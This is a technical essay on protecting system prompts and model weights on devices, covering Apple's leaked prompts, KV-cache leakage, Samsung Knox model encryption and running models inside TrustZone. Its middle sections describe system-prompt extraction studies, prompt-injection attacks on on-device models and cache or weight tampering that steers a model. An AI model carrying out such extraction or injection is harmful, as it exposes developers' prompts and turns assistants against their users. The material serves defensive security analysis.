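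Developers can't guarantee a model's behaviour by putting instructions in a prompt. One prompt, for expanding email replies, ended with "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information." According to heise online's *AI*, a news report on the find, commentators doubted that this would work. Some also doubted the instruction to answer only in valid JSON, and said the software around the model has to check each answer and try again if it is malformed.

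The files exposed the wording of the prompts, how some features work and the limits Apple had set for the model. None of these reports mentions passwords, user data or weights in the files. The prompts were templates that the software combines with the user's text.

Copying a prompt was also not enough to copy a feature. A competitor who pasted Apple's Photos prompt into another model would probably get different results, because the feature may also depend on an adapter, a small set of extra weights that tunes a model for one task. Willison first took the files as a sign that Apple was relying on prompts instead of adapters, but then added that an adapter can be trained to work with a particular prompt, so Apple might be using both. Apple's report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes adapters for specific features, along with separate guardrail models that intercept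 harmful prompts.

Some of Apple's prompts had leaked even earlier. AppleInsider's *Discovered Apple Intelligence prompts show Apple's attempt at preventing AI disaster* reports that the site obtained them from people familiar with the matter before Apple announced the features in June 2024. Encrypting the files on the Mac would not have stopped that leak.

### Sealed disk images

Apple now ships many of its AI components in cryptexes. A cryptex is a disk image (a single file that contains a whole file system) with a cryptographic seal, which macOS checks before using the contents. The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival*, an article on macOS 15.5, traces the process through the system log:

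1. During startup, macOS validates the signed file that contains the cryptex.
2. It begins attaching the cryptex to the Mac's own file system.
3. It checks the root hash, a single fingerprint of everything in the image.
4. If the check succeeds, macOS finishes attaching the cryptex, and other software can use the files.

The Mac in the article loaded 23 of these images, totalling 7.2 gigabytes, in 0.78 seconds. By macOS 26.2 there were 28, which typically loaded in less than half a second, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Which cryptexes does macOS Tahoe load?*. Most are named after a model or a feature, such as mail replies, summaries or proofreading. They are in the same part of the system where the tester found the prompts in 2024, but neither article establishes whether any of them contains prompts, or whether Apple now encrypts the prompts.

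A file can be protected from changes without being secret. For example, one of the 23 images contains the list of authorities whose certificates the Mac trusts when it connects to a website. According to the Eclectic Light Company, the files inside are ordinary certificates and settings. The list is public, so there is no reason to hide them, but an attacker who could add an entry might impersonate a bank's website. A developer can protect a system prompt the same way, by signing it, letting anyone read it, and having the device reject an altered copy.

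A seal that the operating system checks can't be relied on against someone who controls the operating system. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), a study of the models built into Apple's systems, notes that Apple's devices check the seal on the system's storage at startup, not each time a program uses a file. On a jailbroken virtual iPhone, where they could suspend the seal, the researchers changed 16 bytes in the weights of one built-in model, which flipped its answer for seven of eight test inputs. They observed no check that caught the change. Their test involved the main system storage, not a cryptex.

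Apple doesn't encrypt all of its own models either, although it offers encryption to other developers through Core ML. Agyemang and colleagues found readable weights in 368 of the 1,137 model files they collected.

Encryption might not have kept the prompts from a determined owner. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that they read Apple Intelligence's access tokens from the protected credential store of a Mac they controlled.

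### How a prompt differs from weights

Encrypting a prompt adds almost no delay. At a gigabyte per second, a device would decrypt a 12-kilobyte prompt in 12 microseconds, compared with four seconds for a 4-gigabyte model. A leaked prompt is also easier to replace than a leaked model, because the developer can rewrite the prompt and send out an update, whereas training a new model may take months.

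Keeping the prompt hidden is harder while the model runs. For each request, the app joins the prompt to the user's text and passes both to the software that runs the model. If the app logs its requests for debugging, the log also contains the prompt. Even if the app wipes the text immediately, the model's memory still contains a kind of copy.

This copy is in the KV cache. A language model reads text as tokens, and for each token, every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. (This kind of key is unrelated to encryption.) The model needs these lists for every later token, so the software keeps them in memory instead of recomputing them. The system prompt comes first and rarely changes, so an app can save time by keeping the prompt's part of the cache between requests.

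The cache is much bigger than the text. Take a model with 32 layers, in which each key and each value consists of 1,024 numbers of two bytes:

bytes per token = 2 × 32 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072

A prompt of 2,000 words is about 2,700 tokens, so its cache takes up about 350 megabytes, nearly 30,000 times as much as the text. A protected area of the device that easily holds the prompt may be too small for the cache.

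Someone who gets the cache may be able to work out the prompt. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) explains that each cache entry corresponds directly to a token of the input. The paper considers an attacker who also has the model's weights and wants to recover the exact wording. Since the same model turns the same text into the same numbers, the attacker can check guesses against the cache. The paper is about cloud services, but a cache on a phone has the same structure. Keeping the weights secret would make the attack harder, but many apps use models whose weights are public.

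Deleting the prompt's part of the cache may not remove every trace of the prompt. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) reports a side observation about caches made from a person's family name followed by a document. The researchers kept only the document's part of the cache, but the model could still occasionally reproduce the name when they reused that part. This is plausible because each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. The researchers now compute a document's cache from the document alone. An app that saves caches to storage should do the same, or encrypt the caches as carefully as the prompt.

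The cache also needs protection from tampering. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes running AI assistants in isolated virtual machines, warns that an attacker who alters the cache could steer the model without changing the visible prompt. A signature on the prompt file would not detect the change.

### Getting the prompt by asking

Encryption can't stop the model from repeating its prompt to a user who asks for it.

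Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, tested 41 commercial models with an automated agent that learns which questioning strategies work best on each model. It chooses from 28 fixed strategies, some single questions and others longer conversations, and had 20 attempts per model. They report success on all 41 models, and a single direct request was enough for 33 of them.

The researchers did not know most of the real prompts, so for the 100% figure they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts produced similar descriptions. Only 2% of the extractions were word for word. Another 29% recovered detailed rules, and 68% yielded only the model's basic identity and general guidelines that most assistants share. A model might well give such a description from its training, whatever its prompt contains.

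Consistent answers can also be false. Of the 41 models, 11 named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never gave the right one. But the method recovers real content at least some of the time. When the agent questioned Grok, whose developer xAI has published its prompt, the extracted text scored 0.89 for similarity in meaning to the published prompt, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

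Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, runs as a program on the user's computer, and other people had already extracted its prompts by unpacking that program. For one component, the description that Zheng and colleagues obtained by asking scored 0.94 against the unpacked text. Hiding the text in the installed program would have prevented only extraction by unpacking.

The researchers also gave four models prompts that they had written themselves, so they could measure the leak directly. They tried each model with no defence, with an instruction not to reveal the prompt, and with a detailed description of extraction attacks and how to respond to them. The scores show how similar the extracted text was to the real prompt:

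| Model | No defence | Told not to reveal it | Told how attacks work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple instruction reduced the average by 6%, but Claude leaked slightly more with it than without it. The detailed defence reduced the average by 18.4%. It's hard to tell how much leaked at a score of 0.587, because unrelated prompts for similar assistants would also be somewhat similar. The results date from January 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

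*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) counted exact copies of the prompt as well as looser matches. Across five models and three collections of prompts, it found that even very large models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, were significantly vulnerable. It also tested filtering as a defence, in which an app compares each answer with the prompt and withholds any that repeats it. This may work in a data centre, but on a phone the filter is part of the app, so an owner who controls the phone can switch it off. A filter that looks for the exact wording would also miss paraphrases, which made up most of what Zheng and colleagues recovered.

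### Whether the prompt should be secret

*LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It also advises them to keep passwords and other credentials out of the prompt. If a leaked prompt causes serious damage, OWASP argues, the underlying mistake was to put a credential there or to rely on the model to check users' permissions. OWASP adds that attackers can discover many of a prompt's rules by using the product and watching how it responds.

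Abdollahi and colleagues argue that prompts deserve protection because companies put a lot of work into them and a leak makes prompt injection easier. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. An assistant's prompt may list the tools it can use, such as one for sending messages, and the conditions for using them. An attacker who knows these can write instructions that name those tools and meet those conditions.

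OWASP's advice on credentials is hard to dispute. Suppose an app's prompt contains a key to the company's customer database, and a million people install the app. Any of them can extract the key and use it from another computer, and encrypting the prompt would at best delay this. The company can cancel the key, but then the assistant stops working for everyone until they update the app.

OWASP's claim that disclosure isn't the real risk is less well supported, and one of its own examples suggests that disclosure matters. In that example, an attacker extracts a prompt that forbids offensive content, external links and running code, then uses prompt injection to bypass these rules and run code on the system. The leak helped by showing the attacker which rules to bypass. OWASP could rightly reply that the system should never have relied on the prompt to prevent code from running, and that the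 attacker could have found the rules by trial and error. But trial and error takes time and may attract attention.

Abdollahi and colleagues cite earlier work for their claim about injection but don't test it. Their experiments measure their system's speed. Evidence from Apple's on-device model suggests that attackers can often succeed without knowing the system prompt. *Rotten Apples*, by researchers at RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, reports that injection succeeded in 76 of 100 trials with randomly chosen system prompts. Apple has since addressed this weakness. The researchers did not compare these trials with attacks tailored to a known prompt, so knowing the prompt might still have raised the success rate. Knowing the prompt may also matter more for an assistant with many tools than for the simple text tasks in such a test.

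Even if the prompt is perfectly hidden, an attacker can test injections on their own phone, unobserved, until one works, and then email it to other users. Secrecy slows the search but doesn't prevent it. A developer would do better to limit what the assistant can do after an injection succeeds, for instance by having the app ask the user to confirm every payment.

The commercial reason for keeping a system prompt secret is stronger when its exact wording is valuable. A company that spent months tuning a long prompt may reasonably want to stop competitors from copying it. But a competitor who gets a good description of the prompt by asking the model may not need the exact text. The company would also have to protect both the prompt file and the prompt's cache on every customer's device.

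### Sorting one assistant's prompt

Take a furniture shop whose phone app includes an assistant. The model runs on the phone, and the developer's first draft of the prompt contains everything the assistant might need. The developer could divide it up like this:

| Part of the prompt | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Be friendly and keep answers under 80 words | May be public |
| Tool list | Look up an order, start a return, request a refund | Needs integrity only |
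| Published business rules | Customers can return items within 30 days | Needs integrity only |
| Private business rules | Offer up to 15% off to a customer who is about to cancel | Must stay on a server |
| API key | The credential for the shop's order database | Must stay on a server |

The tone instructions are obvious to anyone who chats with the assistant. If somebody changes them, the assistant becomes rude or long-winded, which is annoying but not dangerous. The developer may as well sign them with the rest of the prompt, since this takes no extra work.

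An attacker learns little from reading the tool list, because customers can already see that the app handles returns, but changing the list could do more harm. If malicious software replaced the description of the order lookup with that of the refund tool, a customer who asked where their sofa was might end up requesting a refund. The return period is also public, but if an attacker changed it in the prompt, the assistant might give a customer the wrong period and the customer might send an item back too late. A signature lets the app detect these changes, provided that the attacker hasn't also taken control of the app or the operating system.

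The discount rule is different because customers who know about it will threaten to cancel. The assistant only needs a tool for asking the shop's server whether a discount is available. The server checks the customer's account, applies the rule and sends back an offer. A persistent customer may still discover that discounts exist, but the server can limit how often each account receives one.

The API key stays on the server too. When customers sign in, the server gives the app a temporary token that works only for their own orders. A customer who extracts the token from their phone can access only their own account. The assistant can't look up orders without a network connection, but it can still answer questions about the return policy.

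The server must also check requests against the published rules. The signature protects customers from other people's tampering, but a customer who controls the phone can bypass the signature check, rewrite the return policy in the prompt, and have the assistant request a refund for a two-year-old table. The request fails if the server compares the purchase date with the real policy.

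## Samsung Knox and keys held in a phone's secure hardware

Knox ML Model Protection was a Samsung service that let developers encrypt a model so that, by design, only Samsung devices running unmodified system software could decrypt it. (Knox is Samsung's name for its devices' security features.) Samsung introduced the service in 2021 and withdrew it with Android 15. The service's most important key stayed inside the phone's secure hardware. But each model's key left that hardware, and the phone decrypted the model outside it, so an attacker with full control of Android could probably still copy the model.

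### Encrypting the model

Suppose a courier company has trained a 400-megabyte model to spot damaged parcels and wants to install it on its drivers' phones. The company runs Samsung's encryption tool on an ordinary computer. It gives the tool the model and a policy file, which lists the apps that may use the model, and the tool produces one encrypted package. Samsung's *Securing ML models* describes the keys involved:

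| Key | Who creates it | What protects it | Where it is | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Origin Key, private half | Samsung | On its way to a phone, a key that belongs to that phone alone | Samsung's key server and the secure area of each phone | The Root Key of every model encrypted for it |
| Model Root Key | The encryption tool, at random for each package | The Origin Key | In the package | Nothing directly; the next two keys derive from it |
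| Model Decryption Key | The tool, and later the phone, by calculation from the Root Key | The secrecy of the Root Key | The phone recalculates it when an app loads the model | The model |
| Model Validation Key | The same, by a slightly different calculation | The secrecy of the Root Key | The phone recalculates it in the secure area | Nothing; it verifies the policy |

The Origin Key is a key pair, and its public half comes with the encryption tool. The tool uses an elliptic-curve method (ECIES) that starts from a fixed, public point G on a curve. The private half of the Origin Key is a secret number d, and the public half is the point d × G. For each package, the tool picks a temporary secret number r and computes r × (d × G). It turns the result into an AES key, encrypts the Root Key with that, and stores r × G beside it. The phone, which has d, can reach the same point from the other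 side:

r × (d × G) = d × (r × G)

Someone who sees only G, d × G and r × G can't feasibly work out this point.

The other two keys come from HMAC-SHA256, a function that mixes a key with other data into 32 bytes and can't feasibly be run backwards. The salt is a random value that the tool generates for each package:

Decryption Key = HMAC-SHA256(Root Key, salt, first constant)

Validation Key = HMAC-SHA256(Root Key, salt, second constant)

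The tool then encrypts the model with AES-GCM under the Decryption Key. It splits a large model into blocks so that several processor cores can decrypt it at once. If one core decrypts a gigabyte per second, the courier company's model takes 0.4 seconds on one core and 0.1 seconds on four. All the blocks share one key, so each needs its own IV to avoid repeating the keystream. The tool also uses GCM to authenticate each block's position number, so if an attacker swaps two blocks, their tags no longer match.

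The policy identifies each permitted app by its name, its developer's signing key and a minimum version. The tool uses the Validation Key to compute an authentication code over the policy and other details of the package. A competitor who adds their own app to the policy would need a new code, which they can't compute without the Root Key.

However, the code doesn't prove who made the package. Anyone with Samsung's tool could encrypt a different model with a policy that permits the courier company's app, and the code would be valid. Samsung's description doesn't mention a developer signature. If the company ships the package inside its app, the app's signature protects the package from replacement. If the app downloads the package separately, the company should sign it and have the app check the signature.

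According to Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model*, developers can publish the finished package on an open web server. The package's secrecy depends entirely on the private half of the Origin Key.

### How the Origin Key reaches a phone

The private half of the Origin Key starts in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys in a data centre. Before sending it to a phone, Samsung's key server requires an attestation that the phone is running approved software. Samsung's *Knox Device Health Attestation* describes how this check works on phones that a company manages:

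1. The server that wants the check gets a random number from Samsung's attestation server and passes it to the phone.
2. A program in TrustZone, the secure area of the phone's main chip, collects the name, version and developer key of the app that made the request, information about the phone's current state, and readings from fuses in the chip.
3. The program signs these details, and the random number, with a key that Samsung's own certificate vouches for.
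4. The attestation server checks the signature and the random number. An old attestation contains the wrong number, so an attacker can't reuse one from before the phone was compromised.

If the phone passes, the key server sends the Origin Key over an encrypted connection to the Knox ML Trusted Applet, a small Samsung program in the phone's TrustZone. Only Samsung's model service on the phone can start this transfer. The server also encrypts the Origin Key with a key derived from the phone's Device Root Key, so an intercepted copy is useless on any other phone.

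On the phone, this chain of keys ends at the hardware root key. TrustZone programs can request that the hardware use this key, according to Samsung's *Hardware-Backed Security*. Samsung uses it to encrypt the Device Root Key.

Attestation depends on trusted boot, a series of checks that the phone runs as it starts. The first program is in read-only memory, so nobody can change it. Each program checks the next before running it, and the chip's fuses contain the public key for verifying Samsung's signatures. Other fuses record the oldest version of the startup software that the phone may run, so an attacker can't reinstall a version with a known security hole.

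If the phone loads an unsigned operating system kernel, it permanently blows another fuse, called the Warranty Bit. From then on, the phone can't decrypt keys that Keystore had tied to the device, even if the owner reinstalls Samsung's software. The applet likewise provides model keys only on trusted firmware.

These measures stop people from taking over their own phones by installing a modified version of Android, which is a common method. Aldoseri, Chothia and colleagues note in *Symbolic verification for device and application integrity remote attestation protocols on Android* that people can usually get around software-only checks by repackaging the app or rooting the phone (gaining full control of its operating system). A signature from the phone's hardware is harder to fake than the result of a software-only check.

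The startup checks don't catch an attacker who later exploits a bug in genuine Android. The attacker would still have to get past the protections that operate while the phone runs. Samsung's *Trusted Computing Platform* describes one that restricts what the kernel may do to critical parts of the system. Samsung's key server might not detect a successful attack, because the phone receives the Origin Key only once and the attestation shows the phone's condition only on that day.

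### Where the decrypted model goes

When the courier company's app loads the model, it passes the package to the Knox ML Service, a Samsung program on the phone. The service checks that the policy permits the app, then requests the model's key from the applet in TrustZone. The applet decrypts the Root Key, derives the Decryption Key and returns it to the service. The service decrypts the model and sends it to the main processor, the graphics processor or an AI chip. The app can only send inputs and receive answers.

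Both the Decryption Key and the model have now left TrustZone. Samsung doesn't name the operating system the service runs under, but it is almost certainly Android, where an attacker who controls the kernel can read the service's memory. Apps reach the service through Binder, Android's channel for communication between programs, and the service shares the model with other system services through shared memory.

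Such an attacker may prefer to take the Decryption Key, which is only 32 bytes. Anyone with that key can download the public package and decrypt it on a laptop. The key decrypts only one package, but the attacker can take the key for each model whose app runs on the phone.

Samsung's promises do not rule out this weakness. *Encrypt and execute model* claims that the service prevents "all third party apps" from accessing the weights, but this claim does not cover an attacker who controls Android itself. *Machine Learning and Neural Model encryption* promises that the phone never stores the plaintext model, but such an attacker can copy it from working memory. *Knox for Machine Learning* promises that only uncompromised devices can run the models. The design therefore relies on keeping attackers from taking control of Android, and offers little protection once they have done so.

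The service clears the model from memory when the app ends its session, but Samsung warns that traces may remain in the graphics processor's memory for some time. Sun and colleagues found the same problem in ordinary Android apps, although in Samsung's case another app would also need a way to read the leftover memory.

*Secure Containers in Android* (2016) criticized an earlier Knox feature for working outside TrustZone. It found that Knox 1.0, which encrypted users' files, left the password, the keys and the files in plaintext in Android. The paper suggested that Samsung had wanted to reuse existing components. It recommended decrypting everything inside TrustZone and letting Android request only particular pieces of data. The model service followed part of this advice by keeping the Origin Key inside TrustZone, but it still decrypted the model outside.

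Speed and memory probably explain the choice. In the blog post *End-to-End Android On-Device AI Model Security*, xckevin estimates that a 100-megabyte model takes several seconds to run on a processor core in the secure area, compared with tens of milliseconds on a specialized chip, but gives no measurements to support these figures. The post also puts the memory available in the secure area at a few dozen megabytes at most, too little for the courier company's model, though researchers have since found ways to run much larger models in TrustZone.

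The policy doesn't stop people from misusing a permitted app. Samsung acknowledges that such an app can query the model without limit, for instance to find inputs that fool the model. An owner who takes control of the app while it is running can do the same, as Pastuszak did with Apple's encrypted models. The policy check would still succeed because the app's name, version and signing key haven't changed.

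### One Origin Key for many phones

The design implies that phones share an Origin Key, though Samsung doesn't say so outright. The encryption tool contains one public half, and the developer never specifies which phones will receive the package, so every phone that opens it must have the matching private half. Samsung may have used more than one Origin Key, since each package specifies which one to use and a phone collects "all necessary" keys at setup. Samsung doesn't say how many there were or how many phones shared each.

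An attacker who extracted a shared Origin Key from one phone could decrypt every package made for that key, including models from companies whose apps had never been on the phone. The attacker would still need to get the packages, but Samsung says developers may publish them. The attacker could do this on a laptop, where no attestation or policy applies. From the Root Key, the attacker could also compute the Validation Key and write new policies for existing models. Encrypting the Origin Key separately for each phone would not help, because that protects the key only on its way to the phone.

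The alternative is to give each phone its own wrapping key and have a server wrap the data key (Samsung's Decryption Key) separately for each, which takes 40 megabytes per model for a million phones. The two designs compare as follows for a million phones that all use the same 100 models:

| | Shared Origin Key | A separate key for each phone |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapped model keys | 100, one in each package | 100 million, or 4 gigabytes in total |
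| Installing another model | Needs only the package | Needs the package and a wrapped key from the server |
| Extracting the key from one phone | Opens every package made for that Origin Key | Opens the models whose keys the server sent to that phone |
| Responding to the theft | Give all phones a new Origin Key and update every package | Stop sending keys to that phone |

Sharing the key is convenient because developers don't need to run a key server or keep a list of phones, and a phone that already has the Origin Key can open a new package offline. Storage doesn't justify sharing it, since a server can easily store four gigabytes.

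In the table's example, separate keys make little difference, because every phone has all 100 models. They help much more when phones have different models. If the courier company's phones never receive a bank's face-recognition model, someone who extracts a key from a driver's phone can't open the bank's model.

xckevin goes further and uses a different data key on every phone. The app receives the model, encrypts it with a key that the phone's secure hardware has just generated, and stores the result. No two phones then have the same encrypted file. But the model reaches the app in readable form before the app encrypts it, so an owner who controls the phone can copy it at that moment. The post also warns that Android may permanently invalidate the key after a system upgrade or a change to the screen lock. Nobody can decrypt the stored model after that, so the app has to download it again.

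### Changing keys and revoking access

Replacing the data key requires sending far more data than replacing the wrapping keys, because every phone needs a newly encrypted copy of the model. For a million phones, the courier company would have to send 400 terabytes instead of 40 megabytes, ten million times as much.

The company can avoid this extra download by changing the data key only when it releases a new model, which the phones have to download anyway. Samsung's tool did this automatically by generating a new Root Key for every package. Changing the key without changing the model achieves little, because an attacker who has the old package and its key already has the weights.

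The company may not be able to withdraw an old app version's permission by issuing a new package. Suppose it finds a security hole in version 5 of its app and makes a new package whose policy requires version 6. The old package still exists, with a policy that permits version 5 and a valid authentication code. Samsung's tool also takes a policy version number, which a phone could use to reject old packages, but Samsung doesn't describe such a check.

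A key server can refuse to send keys to a phone that fails attestation, but this doesn't protect the Origin Key on a phone that passed earlier and already has it. The Warranty Bit can disable keys on the phone without contacting a server, but only if the attacker does something that blows the fuse.

None of these measures affects a model that someone has already copied, because the copy needs no key and the software running it never contacts Samsung or the courier company. Revocation can keep the thief from getting the next version, which helps most when developers improve their models often and does little when the same model will still be valuable in five years.

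### The 2022 attack on Samsung's wrapped keys

So far I have assumed that the secure hardware keeps its keys secret.

About 100 million Samsung phones had a flaw that let an attacker extract keys that were never supposed to leave the phone's secure area. Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool (2022) reported it in *Trust Dies in Darkness*, after reverse-engineering Keymaster, the TrustZone program behind Android's Keystore, on the Galaxy S8, S9, S10, S20 and S21.

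Keymaster wraps each key with AES-GCM and lets Android store the result. The flaw was that an attacker who controlled Android could make Keymaster use the same IV twice. The attacker takes a wrapped key they want to read, then has Keymaster wrap a second key, which they already know, under the same wrapping key and IV. As with any reused IV, the keystreams cancel out:

unknown key = wrapped unknown key XOR wrapped known key XOR known key

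The attacker never learns the secret in the chip. The hardware protected that secret as intended, but the software used it carelessly.

Newer phones normally wrapped keys in a way that prevented this, but they still supported the older format. Shakevsky and colleagues found that an attacker could make a newer phone fall back to that format, and they extracted keys from the latest models. The fuses that block old software did not stop the attack, because the current software still supported the old format.

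The researchers used the flaw to bypass a login based on FIDO2 WebAuthn, a standard in which a device proves the user's identity with a secret key. They also used it to break Google's Secure Key Import, the Android feature that lets a server send a key directly to a phone's secure hardware. A developer might well choose that feature to deliver a model's key.

Samsung fixed both problems before the paper appeared. A security update in August 2021 stopped callers from choosing the IV, and another in October removed the old format. An owner who wants to steal a model can skip these updates, unless the developer's server refuses to send keys to phones without them.

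The study did not test the model service, but it covered some of the phones that supported it. Samsung's *Knox SDK frequently asked questions* lists the S10, S20 and S21 among those phones. Whether the attack could have exposed an Origin Key depends on how the applet stored it, which Samsung's description does not cover. If the applet relied on Keymaster's wrapping, an attacker might have needed only one unpatched phone to open every package made for that key.

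Shakevsky and colleagues partly blame the secrecy of such designs and call for open, proven standards. Reusing an IV is a well-known mistake, and outside experts would probably have caught it sooner if Samsung had published the design.

Some Samsung devices also have Knox Vault, a separate secure processor with its own memory and storage. Samsung says Knox Vault resists physical probing and protects keys even if an attacker compromises the main processor. This would make an Origin Key harder to extract, but it would not protect a model that the phone decrypts in Android.

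### The end of the service

Samsung's *End of support Knox ML Model Protection* announces that the service ended with Android 15 and Knox 3.11, which the *Knox SDK 3.11 release notes* (2025) date to February 2025. Samsung removed the encryption tool from its download page and stopped supporting the service. The notice gives no reason. The service's frequently asked questions page still lists compatible phones and doesn't mention that the service has ended, so a developer who finds that page first could start planning to use it.

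Samsung has since announced a similarly named feature, Knox Enhanced Encrypted Protection, as part of a set of privacy and security updates for phones with personalized AI (Samsung, 2025). Its stated purpose is to protect the user's privacy, which is a different task from hiding a developer's model from the user.

Android 15 lacks the programming interface that opens the encrypted packages. If the courier company's drivers upgrade their phones to it, the app can no longer load its model, even though the package is intact and nobody has revoked a key. The company has to go back to its original, unencrypted model and protect it some other way.

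## Running a whole language model inside Arm TrustZone

Samsung's service kept its main key in TrustZone but decrypted and ran each model outside it. In *TZ-LLM*, presented at the EuroSys conference in 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe a later prototype that runs the model inside TrustZone as well. It keeps the weights encrypted in storage and decrypts them only inside TrustZone, so an attacker who controls the main operating system can't read the key or the decrypted weights.

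The researchers' main problem was speed. A straightforward version took 11.6 seconds to prepare a model with 8 billion weights before it could start on the user's question. Decryption took only 0.9 seconds of that, while finding enough protected memory took far longer.

### How TrustZone divides a phone

TrustZone gives a phone's processor two states, normal and secure. According to Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2021), the normal state runs the main operating system and its apps. The secure state runs a much smaller operating system and a few trusted programs, such as one that manages keys. The same processor cores switch between the two states. Each switch goes through the secure monitor, a small program with the highest privileges, which saves one state's registers and restores the other's.

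Every request to read or write memory carries a mark showing whether it came from the secure side or the normal side. A memory controller keeps a list of protected regions and blocks normal requests to them. Only secure software can change the list. The secure side can also read normal memory, so the two sides exchange messages there.

The protected regions are in the phone's ordinary memory chips. Phones also have some protected memory on the main chip, which is harder to attack, but Arm gives its typical size as a couple of hundred kilobytes. An 8-gigabyte model is about 40,000 times larger.

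Some devices in the phone can read memory without going through the processor cores. One of them is the neural processing unit (NPU), which does the multiplications in AI models much faster than the cores can. An attacker who controlled the NPU could use it to copy the weights out of protected memory, so TrustZone also assigns each device to one of the two sides and checks its memory requests. Phone makers usually assign the NPU to the normal side because camera and photo apps use it.

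The main operating system usually controls when the secure side runs. An attacker who has compromised that system can therefore stop a protected model from answering, but this doesn't reveal the weights.

### Which program gets the key

TZ-LLM encrypts the weights with a model key, which the phone stores encrypted with a hardware-protected key that belongs to the TEE. Only the secure operating system can decrypt the model key, and it gives the key only to the trusted program that runs the model. A flaw in another trusted program therefore doesn't automatically expose the model.

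*TZ-LLM* doesn't explain how its secure operating system tells trusted programs apart when it unwraps keys. OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TrustZone, shows one way to do it. OP-TEE's *Secure storage* describes a chain that starts from the hardware root key:

device key = HMAC-SHA256(hardware root key, chip ID and a fixed text)

program key = HMAC-SHA256(device key, the program's identifier)

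The program key then encrypts a random key for each file. Another trusted program can't open the file because its different identifier gives it a different program key. Files copied to another phone can't be decrypted there because that phone has a different root key.

This chain fails if the root key isn't secret. OP-TEE warns that its software uses the same constant on every platform in place of the hardware root key, because chip vendors don't publish how to read the real one. Anyone can look up the constant and compute the other keys. NVIDIA's *Secure Storage* says that the company's version of OP-TEE supports a real root key on its Jetson Orin boards, so a developer who relies on OP-TEE needs to check which key each device uses.

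The developer also has to get the model key onto each phone, which *TZ-LLM* doesn't cover. A server could check an attestation and then send the key to the phone's secure hardware, as Samsung's server did. And the phone must accept the inference program as trusted software. In *FlexServe*, a later system from the same institute, the phone's maker signs this program, so an independent app developer could not install their own without the maker's help.

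### Where the 11.6 seconds go

The researchers measured the straightforward version with Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, stored at eight bits per weight. The weights take up about 8 gigabytes. The program loads them when a request arrives and releases the memory afterwards, so it repeats these steps for every request:

| Step | Time | Share of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start the inference program and read the model's description | 2.3 s | 20% |
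| Obtain protected memory | up to 4.2 s | 36% |
| Read the encrypted weights from storage | about 4.2 s | 36% |
| Decrypt the weights | 0.9 s | 8% |
| Total | 11.6 s | 100% |

The reading time is the total time minus the time for the other steps. It is consistent with the test machine's storage speed of about 2 gigabytes a second.

The largest delay that TrustZone adds is the time it takes to obtain protected memory. Even if decryption took no time, the user would still wait 10.7 seconds. Protection doesn't add the time spent reading the weights, because an unprotected program that loads its model from storage has to read the same 8 gigabytes.

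Memory is slow to obtain because TrustZone can protect only eight regions, and each must be one unbroken stretch. Phones divide memory into pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, and the operating system gives apps whichever pages are free, so the free pages become scattered over time. Linux, which is also the core of Android, can reserve a long stretch for TrustZone and let apps use its pages until TrustZone needs them. Linux then has to find a free page elsewhere for each occupied one, copy the contents and update the app's record of where its data is. To free eight gigabytes, it may have to do this for up to about two million pages.

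The phone could avoid this work by reserving the memory permanently, but then apps could never use it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexServe*, measured how much this slows other software on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Reserving 8 gigabytes for the secure side cut the throughput of a database on the normal side by 43%, from 1,546 to 883 transactions a second. They also found that a OnePlus 12 phone with 16 gigabytes was using 8.8 gigabytes immediately after startup, which left 7.2, too little to hold the model.

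Decryption accounted for only 12% of the delay they measured for 8 gigabytes. Obtaining protected memory took 6.4 seconds, reading the data took 3.3 and decrypting it took 1.3.

These figures don't include computing the answer. The NPU belonged to the normal side, so the straightforward version had to use the processor cores, which took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. TZ-LLM therefore had to make loading faster and get access to the NPU.

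### Loading one layer while another computes

A language model always uses its layers in the same order, so TZ-LLM knows which weights it will need next. It can start computing with the first layer while it loads the later ones. Each new part of the model goes through these steps:

1. The secure operating system asks Linux for the stretch of memory next to the part already loaded. It checks that the address Linux returns really adjoins that part.
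2. Linux reads the encrypted weights from storage directly into the new memory, which is still unprotected.
3. The secure operating system extends the protected region over the new memory, and Linux loses access to it.
4. The inference program decrypts the weights.
5. The model computes with them as soon as the preceding layer has finished.

Linux can safely handle the weights in step 2 because they are still encrypted. Reading them directly into their final location also saves memory and avoids an extra copy. A compromised Linux could supply altered data, so TZ-LLM verifies the weights with checksums.

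The steps can overlap because they use different hardware. Storage delivers the data, the processor cores move pages and decrypt, and the NPU does most of the computing. Suppose the model has 32 equal parts of 250 megabytes. At the speeds in the table, obtaining memory for each part takes about 0.13 seconds, reading it takes 0.13 and decrypting it takes 0.03. Doing everything in sequence takes 9.3 seconds. If storage reads one part while the cores obtain memory for and decrypt others, the total falls to 5.1 seconds, because the cores are then the slowest stage at 0.16 seconds per part.

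If the prompt is long, the user may not notice even those 5.1 seconds, because most of the loading can happen while the NPU processes the prompt. The researchers found that the NPU processes prompts 12.5 times as fast as the cores, which would reduce 164 seconds to about 13. Loading and processing never overlap completely, because some of the model's calculations also need the cores.

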